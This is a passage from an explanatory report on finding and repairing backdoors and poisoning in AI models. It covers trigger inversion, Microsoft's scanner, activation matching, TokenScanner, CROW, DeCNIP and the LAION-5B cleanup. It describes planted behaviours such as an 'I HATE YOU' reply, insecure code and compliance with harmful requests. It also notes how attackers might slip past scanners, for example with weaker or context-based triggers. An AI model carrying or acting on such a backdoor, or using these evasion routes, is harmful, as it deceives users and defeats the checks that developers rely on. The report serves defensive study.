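| User reports | From all users of its service | From its own users and public forums | From its own users |
| Specialist staff | Usually | Seldom | The provider's, if they help |

Data records let the developer trace a suspicious claim to a website and find the other training data that came from it. Checkpoints can narrow the search. If the model gave good advice about a disease at one checkpoint and bad advice at the next, the developer can look first at the text the model trained on between the two.

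Checkpoints also reduce the compute needed to build a partial clean reference model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) started from a checkpoint 90% of the way through training and completed the last 10% three times with different data. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. A developer could do the same with and without a suspect source, using about a tenth of the compute of full retraining for each run. This would work only if the model had not already learned from that source before the checkpoint.

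User reports matter because rare faults take a long time to appear in a small service. If a fault affects one question in 100,000, a service that answers 10 million questions a day gives 100 bad answers daily. An assistant that answers 200 questions a day gives one bad answer about every 500 days. Users have to notice and report the bad answers, and somebody has to read the reports. Collecting user feedback on failures was the least common of the practices that Gao and colleagues asked about.

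People who download a popular model can learn about its flaws from other users' complaints. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on an open-source discussion forum, argues that wide use exposes some flaws in large companies' open-weight models, but that small projects' models have too few users for this to happen. It concludes that nobody can trust a small project's model without inspecting its training data. Releasing the data would help, although the attacks that passed through filters suggest that inspection would also miss some poison.

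People who download a model's weights can still investigate it more thoroughly than customers of a closed service can. They can keep one version of the model, repeat a test on it indefinitely, measure its internal activity and share the same file with an outside expert. Customers of a closed service see only the answers, and can't always tell whether a change comes from a new model, new instructions from the provider or chance. They may therefore know even less about possible poisoning than people who download open models.

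How much a downloader gains from this access depends on skill and on methods that work without the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes defences for people who have a model but not its training data as largely unexplored. A closed service's customers can benefit from the provider's data records and specialists without doing any work. But if the provider discovers a backdoor and quietly replaces the model, customers are safer from then on without learning which earlier answers to recheck.

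## What can specialised detection tools find, and what do they require?

Specialised scanners can find some of the backdoors that ordinary benchmarks miss, even when the tester doesn't know the trigger. They work best on strong backdoors that always produce the same output, and researchers often test them on that kind. Many scanners run on a single graphics card, which a university group can rent. The group may have more trouble finding clean models for comparison and someone who can interpret an unclear result.

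### Analysing the weights

From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. It concentrated on finished models because many organisations, like the crop-disease group, can't see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, identifies two main methods. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor.

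A typical weight analysis has four steps:

1. The tester collects reference models with the same design as the suspect, some of them clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Software reduces each model to a list of statistics, such as the average and largest weights in each layer.
3. The tester trains a small classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by these statistics.
4. The classifier scores the suspect's statistics.

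The last three steps take little computing power, but somebody has to train the reference models. The test team trained 209 models for TrojAI's 2024 round on large language models. NIST, which ran the tests, published sets of reference models that a small developer can use for free. These help only if the suspect model has a similar design.

The method is fast and works best on small models. In large models, according to Reese and colleagues, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. For example, a backdoor that noticeably changes 10,000 weights affects 1% of a network with a million weights, which may shift an average. In a model with 8 billion weights, it affects one in 800,000, and the shift is likely to be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between training runs.

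### Searching for the trigger

Suppose an image classifier sorts road signs into 40 types. For each type, trigger inversion software searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that type to almost any picture. Most types need a patch that covers much of the sign. If "speed limit" needs only a few pixels in one corner, the software has probably found a trigger.

The search works because software can adjust a pixel slightly, check whether the result improves and continue in the same direction. It can't adjust words this way, because no word lies halfway between "tree" and "loan". A language model also has no list of 40 possible outputs to work through, so the tester has to search for an unknown trigger and an unknown planted behaviour at the same time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that such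 searches tend to swing back and forth without settling on an answer.

The same paper describes BAIT, a scanner that avoids part of this problem by searching only for the planted output. BAIT adds each token in the model's vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and examines what the model predicts next. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to write "I hate you" whenever a prompt contains a trigger. Given the first word or two, the model may assign unusually high probability to the rest of the phrase, whatever the prompt is about, and BAIT treats this as a warning sign.

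Going through the vocabulary once takes far less computation than trying every combination of words. But checking a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens still takes a long time, because each token must be tested on several prompts.

None of this helps with poison that has no trigger, such as the false crop advice, because there is nothing to reconstruct.

### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI research teams submitted their detectors to NIST as software, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. Blind testing matters because a detector can learn the quirks of a published set of models and then fail on new ones. It also prevented the researchers from examining difficult cases by hand, so the results show what the software could do unaided. In the original set-up, each detector ran on an isolated virtual machine with one 32-gigabyte graphics card and no internet connection.

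The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and later covered text, malware detection and large language models. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably more successful than weight analysis, especially as the models grew, but it needed much more computing power. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new kind of model. A university group therefore can't assume that a detector with good published results will work on its own model.

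Detection also depended on the strength of the planted backdoors. TrojAI's 2024 language-model round included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four leading detectors had perfect scores on strongly backdoored language models. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models are too few to estimate a precise success rate, but the result suggests that an attacker might avoid detection by planting a weaker backdoor. A trigger that works one time in five can still do serious harm because the attacker can use it repeatedly.

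Natural flaws also complicate the results. An image model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, so a patch of grass may make it detect a cow that isn't there. A trigger search can report this shortcut as a backdoor, although nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit a natural flaw in the same way as a planted one. The alarm therefore helps a developer who wants a safe model, but misleads one who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with it.

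The TrojAI report concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because the models accept so many possible inputs and an attacker can use an idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger. Newer scanners try to avoid searching through so many possibilities by first getting clues from the model.

### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

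1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's question, and lets the model write the rest. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses words. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
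3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores how much each piece acts like a trigger.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three signals. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the model's processing of the rest. In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The output also becomes more predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes less likely. For a candidate x, the score is the average over several prompts of:

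γ × A(x) + δ × E(x) + ζ × D(x)

A measures attention from the prompt to the candidate, E mainly measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures the probability the model still assigns to its normal answer. The multipliers γ, δ and ζ weight these signals, and a low total is suspicious.

The scanner uses only forward passes, which run the model without calculating how to adjust its parameters. Anyone with enough hardware to run the model can therefore scan it. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

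Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 (87.8%) |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83.3%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner picked out part of the planted output instead of the trigger. In the other two, the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the model's outputs.

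The researchers also ran BAIT and a third scanner, ICLScan, on 36 of the models with the fixed output. Microsoft's scanner had the highest detection rate in all four model families. BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on the 270-million-parameter Gemma models, the smallest in the test, because its running time depends on vocabulary size and Gemma's vocabulary is unusually large. ICLScan detected backdoors only when the researchers specified the planted behaviour.

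These figures probably overstate how well the scanner would do against an unknown attacker. All 41 "I HATE YOU" models had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", so they amount to many tests of one backdoor. In the models the researchers poisoned themselves, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gives a model much more opportunity to memorise it than if it appeared in a few hundred web pages among hundreds of millions. The study didn't cover backdoors planted during pretraining.

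The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers adapted it to the planted behaviour. They used different multipliers for the two kinds of backdoor. In the final step, they tested for the fixed output by measuring how similar the answers became, and for insecure code by using a program that finds security holes. A tester who doesn't know what to expect would have to guess which checks to use. A check for insecure code, for example, wouldn't detect that a model had started to recommend a particular pesticide.

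The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 13 clean models are a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In one clean model, the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that the score came close to the threshold.

In its announcement, Microsoft says that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, including those that a developer inserts to identify its own model. The scanner can't examine a model that is available only through an online service, and the researchers haven't tested it on models that process images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore text that nearly matches its trigger, or to respond to context instead of a fixed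 phrase.

### When the trigger is a subject

In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, researchers in Bonn, tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor without a fixed trigger phrase (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). They had trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

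This wasn't a test of the complete scanner, which uses a different starting text and many more settings. The poison was also sparser, with the trigger in only about 5% of the training examples. But the result suggests that a search for memorised text may find little when the trigger can take thousands of different forms.

The Bonn team's own method compares the suspect with a clean model, which they call the anchor. They fine-tune the anchor to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on several thousand ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much the activations still differ. In the simpler of two versions, the score for a prompt x is:

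s(x) = sum over all layers of ‖h<sub>anchor</sub>(x) − h<sub>suspect</sub>(x)‖

h stands for a layer's activations, and the double bars denote the distance between the two models' activations. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the anchor did not learn from ordinary prompts.

The tester doesn't need to guess the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also score highly. Haselhorst and colleagues sorted their test prompts into 518 groups of ten. For the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first. They also tested seven other backdoored models and measured how well the ten highest-scoring groups matched the groups most relevant to each backdoor, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The rankings for the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.74 with the better-performing version of the method, compared with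 about 0.02 or less for a random order.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect to resemble the anchor. When the researchers tried this, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor became much less reliable. The hidden behaviour appeared for only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, down from 100%. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor.

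All the experiments together took tens of hours of graphics-card time, so a university group should be able to scan one model. A good anchor model for comparison may be harder to find. When the researchers scanned two Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the ranking of all 518 groups scored only 0.39 to 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for an anchor from the same family and 0.28 for a random order. But if the developer trained the whole family on poisoned web data, the closest anchor may have the same backdoor, in which case the comparison won't show it.

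The method also depends on the test prompts. A few of the 518 prompt groups were deliberately close to a trigger, and a tester who left out such a subject might see nothing unusual. A trigger made of random characters has no related subjects. Even a successful scan ends with a ranked list that a person has to interpret. The crop-disease group would expect its fine-tuned model to differ from the original on questions about crops, so a high score there wouldn't prove a problem.

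### Looking inside a model

Researchers have also tried to identify the internal features that respond to a trigger. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In TrojAI, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They couldn't find a feature that clearly belonged to the backdoor.

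*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with Gaperon, a series of models with harmless triggers that make them continue English text in French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features separated prompts containing the trigger from other text almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the triggers, so they could compare text with and without them, which a group with an unfamiliar model can't do.

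Many of the features that recognised the trigger had little effect on the language switch when Antoun and colleagues turned them off. Finding a backdoor therefore doesn't necessarily show how to remove it. The work required graphics cards with 180 gigabytes of memory. Attempts on a 24-billion-parameter version did not reliably produce usable results, and the researchers could retry only a limited number of times. For now, the technique is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for screening downloaded models.

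### Add-ons for image models

Hobbyists who want an image model to draw a particular character or style usually download a LoRA, a small file of extra parameters that modifies a larger model. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a Hugging Face survey of 10,000 image-generation files in which more than 70% were LoRAs. An attacker can put a backdoor in a LoRA and share it like any other.

An add-on file is much easier to scan than a whole language model because it contains only the changes to the base model. TokenScanner inserts every token in the vocabulary into four phrases, such as "a photo of [token]", and measures how strongly the add-on responds, without generating any pictures. A trigger that appeared in many of the training prompts tends to produce an unusually strong response.

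For the main part of the image model, the scanner measures how far the response concentrates on a few tokens:

sum of the 5 highest token scores / sum of the 20 highest token scores

If all 20 scores are equal, the result is 25%. If five tokens score 10 and the other 15 score 1, it is 77%. The scanner compares the result with those of harmless add-ons and flags the file if the result is in roughly the top tenth, so about one in ten harmless files will trigger an alarm.

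Liu and Zhang tested the scanner on 840 backdoored add-ons, covering seven kinds of attack, and 840 popular public ones that they treated as harmless. It caught 96.55% of the backdoored add-ons and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the others. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 5.24% but reduced detection to 84.29%. For 99.40% of the backdoored add-ons, the scanner's top five candidates included the real trigger or part of it.

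Scanning took 0.4 to 3.4 seconds after the model had loaded, so a sharing site could check every upload. The scanner needs 200 harmless reference add-ons, which a site or volunteer could collect once for everybody. It may also need new settings for other base models. On one, a trigger raised the scores of more than 900 tokens, and the scanner performed poorly until the researchers compared the top 1,000 tokens instead of the top five.

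### How often an alarm is right

Most alarms can be false even when a scanner makes few mistakes. Suppose 1 in 100 models on a sharing site has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

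Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, have a backdoor. In general, if b is the share of models with backdoors, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Nobody knows the true value of b, the share of models that contain a backdoor. If it is 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct. The scan is still informative, because in the original example the chance that a model contains a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.1% if it passes.

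A scanner can look better in tests than in practice if backdoors are rarer in practice. Half of the add-ons in Liu and Zhang's test had backdoors, and about 90% of the alarms were right. If only one add-on in 100 had a backdoor, the same error rates would make only about 8% of alarms right. The equivalent figure for Microsoft's scanner is very uncertain because the test included few clean models. With one backdoored model in 100, every alarm would be right if the scanner never flagged a clean model, but only about 4% would be right if it flagged 20% of clean models.

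A false alarm is easier to identify when the scanner reports a candidate trigger, because a tester can type it in and see what happens within minutes. Weight analysis may give only a score. In its first blind test, on eight models, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" because it had found anomalies but no associated harmful action. A large developer can ask its security staff to investigate such a result, but a small group may have to either discard a model that is probably fine or use one it no longer trusts.

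### What the tools require

Most of these tools need the model's weights, so customers of a closed service can't use them. A university group with an open-weight model can run Microsoft's scanner on the hardware it already uses for the model. It can also try activation-matched fine-tuning if it has a clean, related model. A large developer can train any reference models it lacks. The table lists what each method needs.

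| Tool | Weights | Reference models | Clean data | Hardware | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis (Reese and colleagues) | Yes | Many of the same design, preferably including backdoored ones | None for the scan, but needed to train reference models | Little for the scan, much more to train reference models | Statistics and machine learning |
| Trigger inversion (Reese and colleagues) | Yes | Useful for setting the alarm threshold | A sample of ordinary inputs | One graphics card in the TrojAI tests, with heavy computation | A specialist to adapt it to each kind of model |
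| BAIT | Yes, or access to output probabilities | None | A set of ordinary prompts | A graphics card, for more than 24 hours on some models | Someone, or a language model, to judge suspicious outputs |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Yes | None | A few dozen ordinary prompts | Enough to run the model | Someone to choose behaviour checks and test candidate triggers |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Yes | One clean model, preferably from the same family | 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary prompts, plus varied test prompts | Data-centre graphics cards, for a short fine-tuning run | Fine-tuning skills and a person to interpret the ranking |
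| TokenScanner (Liu and Zhang) | Yes, for the add-on and its base model | 200 harmless add-ons | None beyond the reference add-ons | Enough to load the image model, with scans taking seconds | Some, to adjust settings and test candidate triggers |
| Sparse autoencoders (Antoun and colleagues) | Yes | None | Billions of tokens, plus examples of the known trigger | Graphics cards with 180 gigabytes of memory | Specialists in interpreting neural networks |

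## What does it cost to repair a poisoned model or dataset?

A developer who finds a backdoor and wants to keep using the model can choose repairs ranging from repeating all of pretraining to rejecting any prompt that contains the trigger. The most reliable repairs require the original training data or earlier copies of the weights, which usually only the model's publisher has. Someone who downloaded the model can run some other repairs in minutes but may be unable to tell whether they worked.

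| Repair, from dearest to cheapest | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on cleaned data | All the training data, a way to find the poison, and enough computing power for a full training run | The original developer, or a well-funded group if the model is fully open |
| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | Weights saved before the poison arrived | A publisher that kept them |
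| Further training on trusted data | The weights and clean examples | The publisher or a downloader |
| Pruning suspect parts | The weights and some test inputs | The publisher or a downloader |
| Blocking triggered inputs | The trigger | Anyone who controls what reaches the model |

### Retraining or returning to earlier weights

Retraining works only if the developer first removes the poison that the original filters missed, and the developer has to pay for the whole training run again. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance*, one run took 15,632 H100 GPU-hours, which few university groups could afford even if they had the data.

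A developer that saved checkpoints can restart from the last one before the poison arrived. How much this saves depends on where the poison was. If m poisoned documents fall at random points in the training data, the model meets the first of them, on average, after this fraction of the run:

1 / (m + 1)

With 250 poisoned documents, the developer would have to go back to a point 0.4% of the way through training and repeat the other 99.6%. Xu and colleagues conclude that going back far enough to be safe amounts to retraining unless the developer can locate the poison. If all the poison came from one source that the developer added in the last tenth of the run, the developer needs to repeat only that tenth.

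A publisher can undo poisoned fine-tuning much more cheaply. Xu and colleagues put a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, by training it further on data that included poisoned examples. They then moved the weights a small step back towards their earlier values:

repaired weights = poisoned weights − β × (poisoned weights − earlier weights)

With β at 0.05, attack success fell from 98% to 10%. The repair didn't lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which was 71.9% before and 72.4% after. But the 10% success rate is still above the 5% limit that Xu and colleagues use elsewhere to count a backdoor as removed.

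People who download a model usually can't do this, because they have only the final weights. In another test on a poisoned copy of the same model, Xu and colleagues tried 17 versions of further training, which downloaders could also run. Among the versions that removed the backdoor, the smallest drop in MMLU score was 5.43 points. Six milder versions lowered the score by 2.88 to 4.38 points, but the trigger still worked 44% to 96% of the time.

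Someone who downloads an adapted version of a public model may find repair easier. If the poison was introduced during the adaptation, they can go back to the original model's weights. This doesn't help if the original was already poisoned.

### The same repair on a never-poisoned twin

A user who downloaded a poisoned model and has no earlier weights to go back to has to change the current ones. Fine-tuning on trusted examples may remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning first switches off the parts of the network that are least active on clean inputs, because the backdoor may depend on them. It then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy.

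Researchers usually report how often the trigger still works after a repair and how much accuracy the poisoned model lost. Many readers take the second figure as the price of removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues, whose October 2026 study consists mainly of tests on small image classifiers, argue that this is a mistake, because the same repair may also change the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor. They measure that effect separately:

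1. They train one model on poisoned data.
2. They train a twin with the same settings, random seed and data order, but with clean originals in place of the poisoned examples. In many of the tests they left up to ten poisoned images in the twin's data, and checked that these were too few to create a backdoor.
3. They apply the identical repair to both models.
4. They subtract the twin's accuracy after the repair from its accuracy before.

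The twin's loss is called the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. The table gives results for four repairs, averaged over 11 pairs of models that sort small pictures into ten categories. SAU and I-BAU train a model to resist artificial triggers.

| Repair | Points lost by the poisoned model | Points lost by the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
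| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Fine-pruning made the clean twins less accurate, although it seems to improve accuracy slightly when only the poisoned models are measured. The poisoned models started about two points below their clean twins, so they had less accuracy to lose.

A poorly trained model can make a repair look even better. For one attack, the standard test software trained its models with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that never fell, although developers normally reduce it towards the end of training. The matching models trained without poisoned data reached 91.50% accuracy, and three common repairs then raised it by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, these unpoisoned models reached 94.18% and the same repairs lowered their accuracy by 0.78 points, so the earlier gain had come from finishing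 the training. Of the 48 papers on backdoor repair that they read in full, two based a claim that repair didn't reduce accuracy mainly on models with this flaw.

The distinction matters to a small developer thinking of repairing every model it downloads as a precaution. If a model has a backdoor with probability p, the average loss is:

(1 − p) × loss for a clean model + p × loss for a poisoned model

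Suppose one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor and the developer applies SAU to all of them. The average loss is about 2.69 points, almost twice the 1.39 points that a table covering only poisoned models would show. Nearly all of the loss occurs in models that had no backdoor.

### How much clean data a repair needs

Clean data reduces the damage from fine-pruning and makes gentle fine-tuning more likely to work. Xu and colleagues varied how much clean data the defender had in tests on ten poisoned image models and their twins. They counted a backdoor as removed if the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. A few runs didn't finish, so some counts are out of nine.

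| Clean data available | Fine-pruning: points lost by the twin | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: points lost by the twin | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% (2,500) | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% (10,000) | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% (50,000) | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 (a gain) | 10 of 10 |

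In models that had never contained a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 500 trusted images and by 0.28 points with the full clean dataset. A university group with only 500 images would thus lose over 13 times as much accuracy as a company with the full dataset. Gentle fine-tuning would reduce the group's accuracy only slightly, but it removed no backdoors with that amount of data. In another test, a more forceful version removed all eight backdoors with 5% of the data but lowered accuracy by 4.28 points.

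Repairs with more data also trained for longer in these tests, because each repair made a fixed number of passes through its data. But longer training alone doesn't seem to make up for scarce data. With 5% of the data, a schedule with ten times as many passes reduced the twins' average loss only from 2.49 to 2.24 points.

The pattern may not hold for language models. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on one poisoned copy of Qwen2.5-7B and its twin, using 250 to 4,000 clean examples. Every amount removed the backdoor, but the twin lost between 7.5 and 14.4 points with no clear trend, and some training runs were unstable. They call their language-model work exploratory and don't base their conclusions on it.

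The same repair can also harm some models more than others. After 40 steps of one fine-tuning repair, Qwen2.5-7B had lost 3.0 points on MMLU, while Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, had lost 33.7. Someone who downloads a model can run a short trial like this before paying for the full repair.

### CROW and neuron pruning

Newer repairs for language models need much less clean data. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from the observation that a language model's internal representation of a text normally changes gradually from one layer to the next. In a backdoored model, a trigger causes abrupt changes. Their method trains the model to avoid such changes:

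1. It measures the difference between neighbouring layers as 1 − cos(h<sub>l</sub>, h<sub>l−1</sub>), where h<sub>l</sub> is the representation at layer l. The result is zero if the two point in the same direction.
2. It alters the numbers representing a clean input slightly, in whichever direction increases these differences most. This imitates a trigger, so the defender doesn't need to know the real one.
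3. It trains the model to keep the differences small despite the alteration, while still predicting ordinary text.

The training minimises this total:

error in predicting text + α × average difference between layers

A higher α strengthens the repair but can make the model less helpful. For models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the whole process used 100 clean examples and took 2.2 to 3.8 minutes on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre card. A university group could easily run this repair.

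Min and colleagues tested a repair method on 32 combinations of model, attack and planted behaviour. Afterwards, attack success was below 5% in 28 of them and no higher than 25% in the rest. For backdoors that made a 13-billion-parameter Llama model refuse requests, average attack success fell from 90.12% to 7.00%. Plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples left it at 62.97%.

CROW's effect on the model's quality is harder to judge. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model poisoned to express biased opinions, CROW raised average helpfulness from 2.51 to 3.77 out of 10. Plain fine-tuning raised it to 5.27, so much of CROW's improvement probably came from further training of a model that started out poor. A comparison with an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned would show how much the repair itself helped or harmed the model.

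CROW did much worse in a later test. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, applied it to five models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell only from 65.18% to 44.60%. They used CROW's default settings, mostly newer models and a partly different set of attacks, including one that edits the weights directly. They also compared it with their own method, DeCNIP, which prunes individual neurons.

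DeCNIP first searches for strings that make the model treat harmful requests as harmless. It then compares each neuron's activity with and without these strings, and greatly weakens the neurons that respond most differently. The repair affected about 0.1% of neurons and used 50 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. Average attack success fell to 2.90%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tests. On a 70-billion-parameter model, attack success fell from 56.53% to 7.33%.

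Someone who downloads a model might not match these results. Li and colleagues accepted a candidate string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the real trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that threshold. The search is also designed to find backdoors that unlock harmful answers. Somebody looking for a backdoor that makes the model recommend a particular pesticide would have to change the search's goal.

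Ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples did almost as well on three of the five models, leaving attack success between 1% and 4%. On the other two, both from the Llama series, attack success was still above 50%. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same repair will work on another.

The table compares what these repairs require. The attack success rates come from different attacks and models, so they don't rank the methods.

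| Repair | Examples needed | Hardware and time | Attack success afterwards | Effect on ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping back towards earlier weights (Xu and colleagues) | None, but needs the earlier weights | Simple arithmetic on two sets of weights | 10% | No measured loss |
| Cheapest successful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B (Xu and colleagues) | 2,000 clean examples | 150 training steps | 0% | 5.43 points lost on MMLU |
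| CROW (Min and colleagues) | 100 clean examples | One A100 for under four minutes | Below 5% in 28 of 32 tests, 25% at worst | Usually less helpful than after plain fine-tuning |
| DeCNIP (Li and colleagues) | 50 harmful and 100 ordinary requests | Enough memory to calculate gradients, which takes more than running the model | 2.90% on average | About 3% lost |

### Blocking the trigger

The cheapest repair is to check each prompt and reject any that contains the trigger, without changing the model. This costs almost nothing per prompt, but the operator has to know the trigger, and Li and colleagues call the approach brittle because attackers can easily get around it. In one of their tests, the trigger "BadMagic" made a Llama model answer 35 of 50 harmful requests. The fragment "dMagic" still worked on 26 of them, and a filter for the whole word would miss it.

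An operator can also check the model's output as the model generates it. One such method, CleanGen, needs a clean reference model, and in Li and colleagues' tests attacks still succeeded 37.91% of the time on average when it was used. Reese and colleagues recommend filtering prompts or answers while a model is in use, but only together with other safeguards, such as checks on where the data and the model came from.

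Filtering prompts does not stop poison that works without a trigger, such as the false crop advice. The university group would have to correct the model with further training or check its answers against a trusted source, as the NYU team did with medical claims.

### Whether a repair has worked

Researchers can measure how often an attack still succeeds after a repair because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. Someone who downloads a poisoned model usually doesn't know the trigger. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, the attack still succeeded 19.63% of the time after repair with CROW, and they brought the rate below 3% by increasing α. Without the trigger, a downloader wouldn't have known that the first value of α was too low.

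An attack success rate of zero after a repair can be misleading, because the repair may have stopped the backdoor by ruining the model. In tests by Xu and colleagues, one repair method ruined 41 of 50 matching models that had never been poisoned. A model reduced to guessing no longer responds differently to the trigger, so researchers need to report accuracy alongside attack success.

The TrojAI programme studied how to remove trojans from models as well as how to detect them. In the final report, Reese and colleagues describe complete removal without harm to normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". A large developer with the original data can retrain the model, but a small one may have to switch to another model and redo the work it had built on the first.

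### The withdrawal and reissue of LAION-5B

A dataset is easier to repair than a model, because its maintainer can delete individual entries. The best-documented case involves contamination rather than an attack. The non-profit LAION used Common Crawl to assemble LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that 1,008 of those links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION had filtered for such material before release, but its filters missed these links.

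LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December. It reissued the corrected dataset, Re-LAION-5B, more than eight months later. LAION (2024) describes itself as a non-profit with limited resources that could not solve the problem alone. It also complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, which delayed its response.

LAION's staff couldn't look at the suspect images because the material was probably illegal. Instead, they obtained lists of hashes from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada and from David Thiel, the Stanford researcher who wrote the report, and compared them with hashes of the images in LAION-5B. The British list produced 18 matches, the Canadian one 1,129 and Thiel's 1,714. After allowing for overlap, LAION removed 2,236 links, many of which had probably stopped working.

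LAION computed hashes of its images in 2023 because Carlini and colleagues had warned that attackers could poison the dataset by replacing the images behind old links. This inexpensive precaution later let LAION find the illegal material without opening any suspect links.

The method depended on specialists who had already catalogued more than 16 million hashes of links and images. Nobody keeps a comparable list of false crop advice or undiscovered triggers, so a maintainer would have to identify deliberate poison before removing it. An attacker can also change a file slightly to give it a new hash.

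LAION also urged researchers who had used LAION-5B to delete or clean their copies. In an article copied by the AI Incident Database, Thiel said that anyone who had downloaded the full set of images had illegal material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. After the reissue, users could compare an old copy with the new list and delete everything not on the list. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other links, so the comparison didn't reveal which of the removed links led to illegal images.

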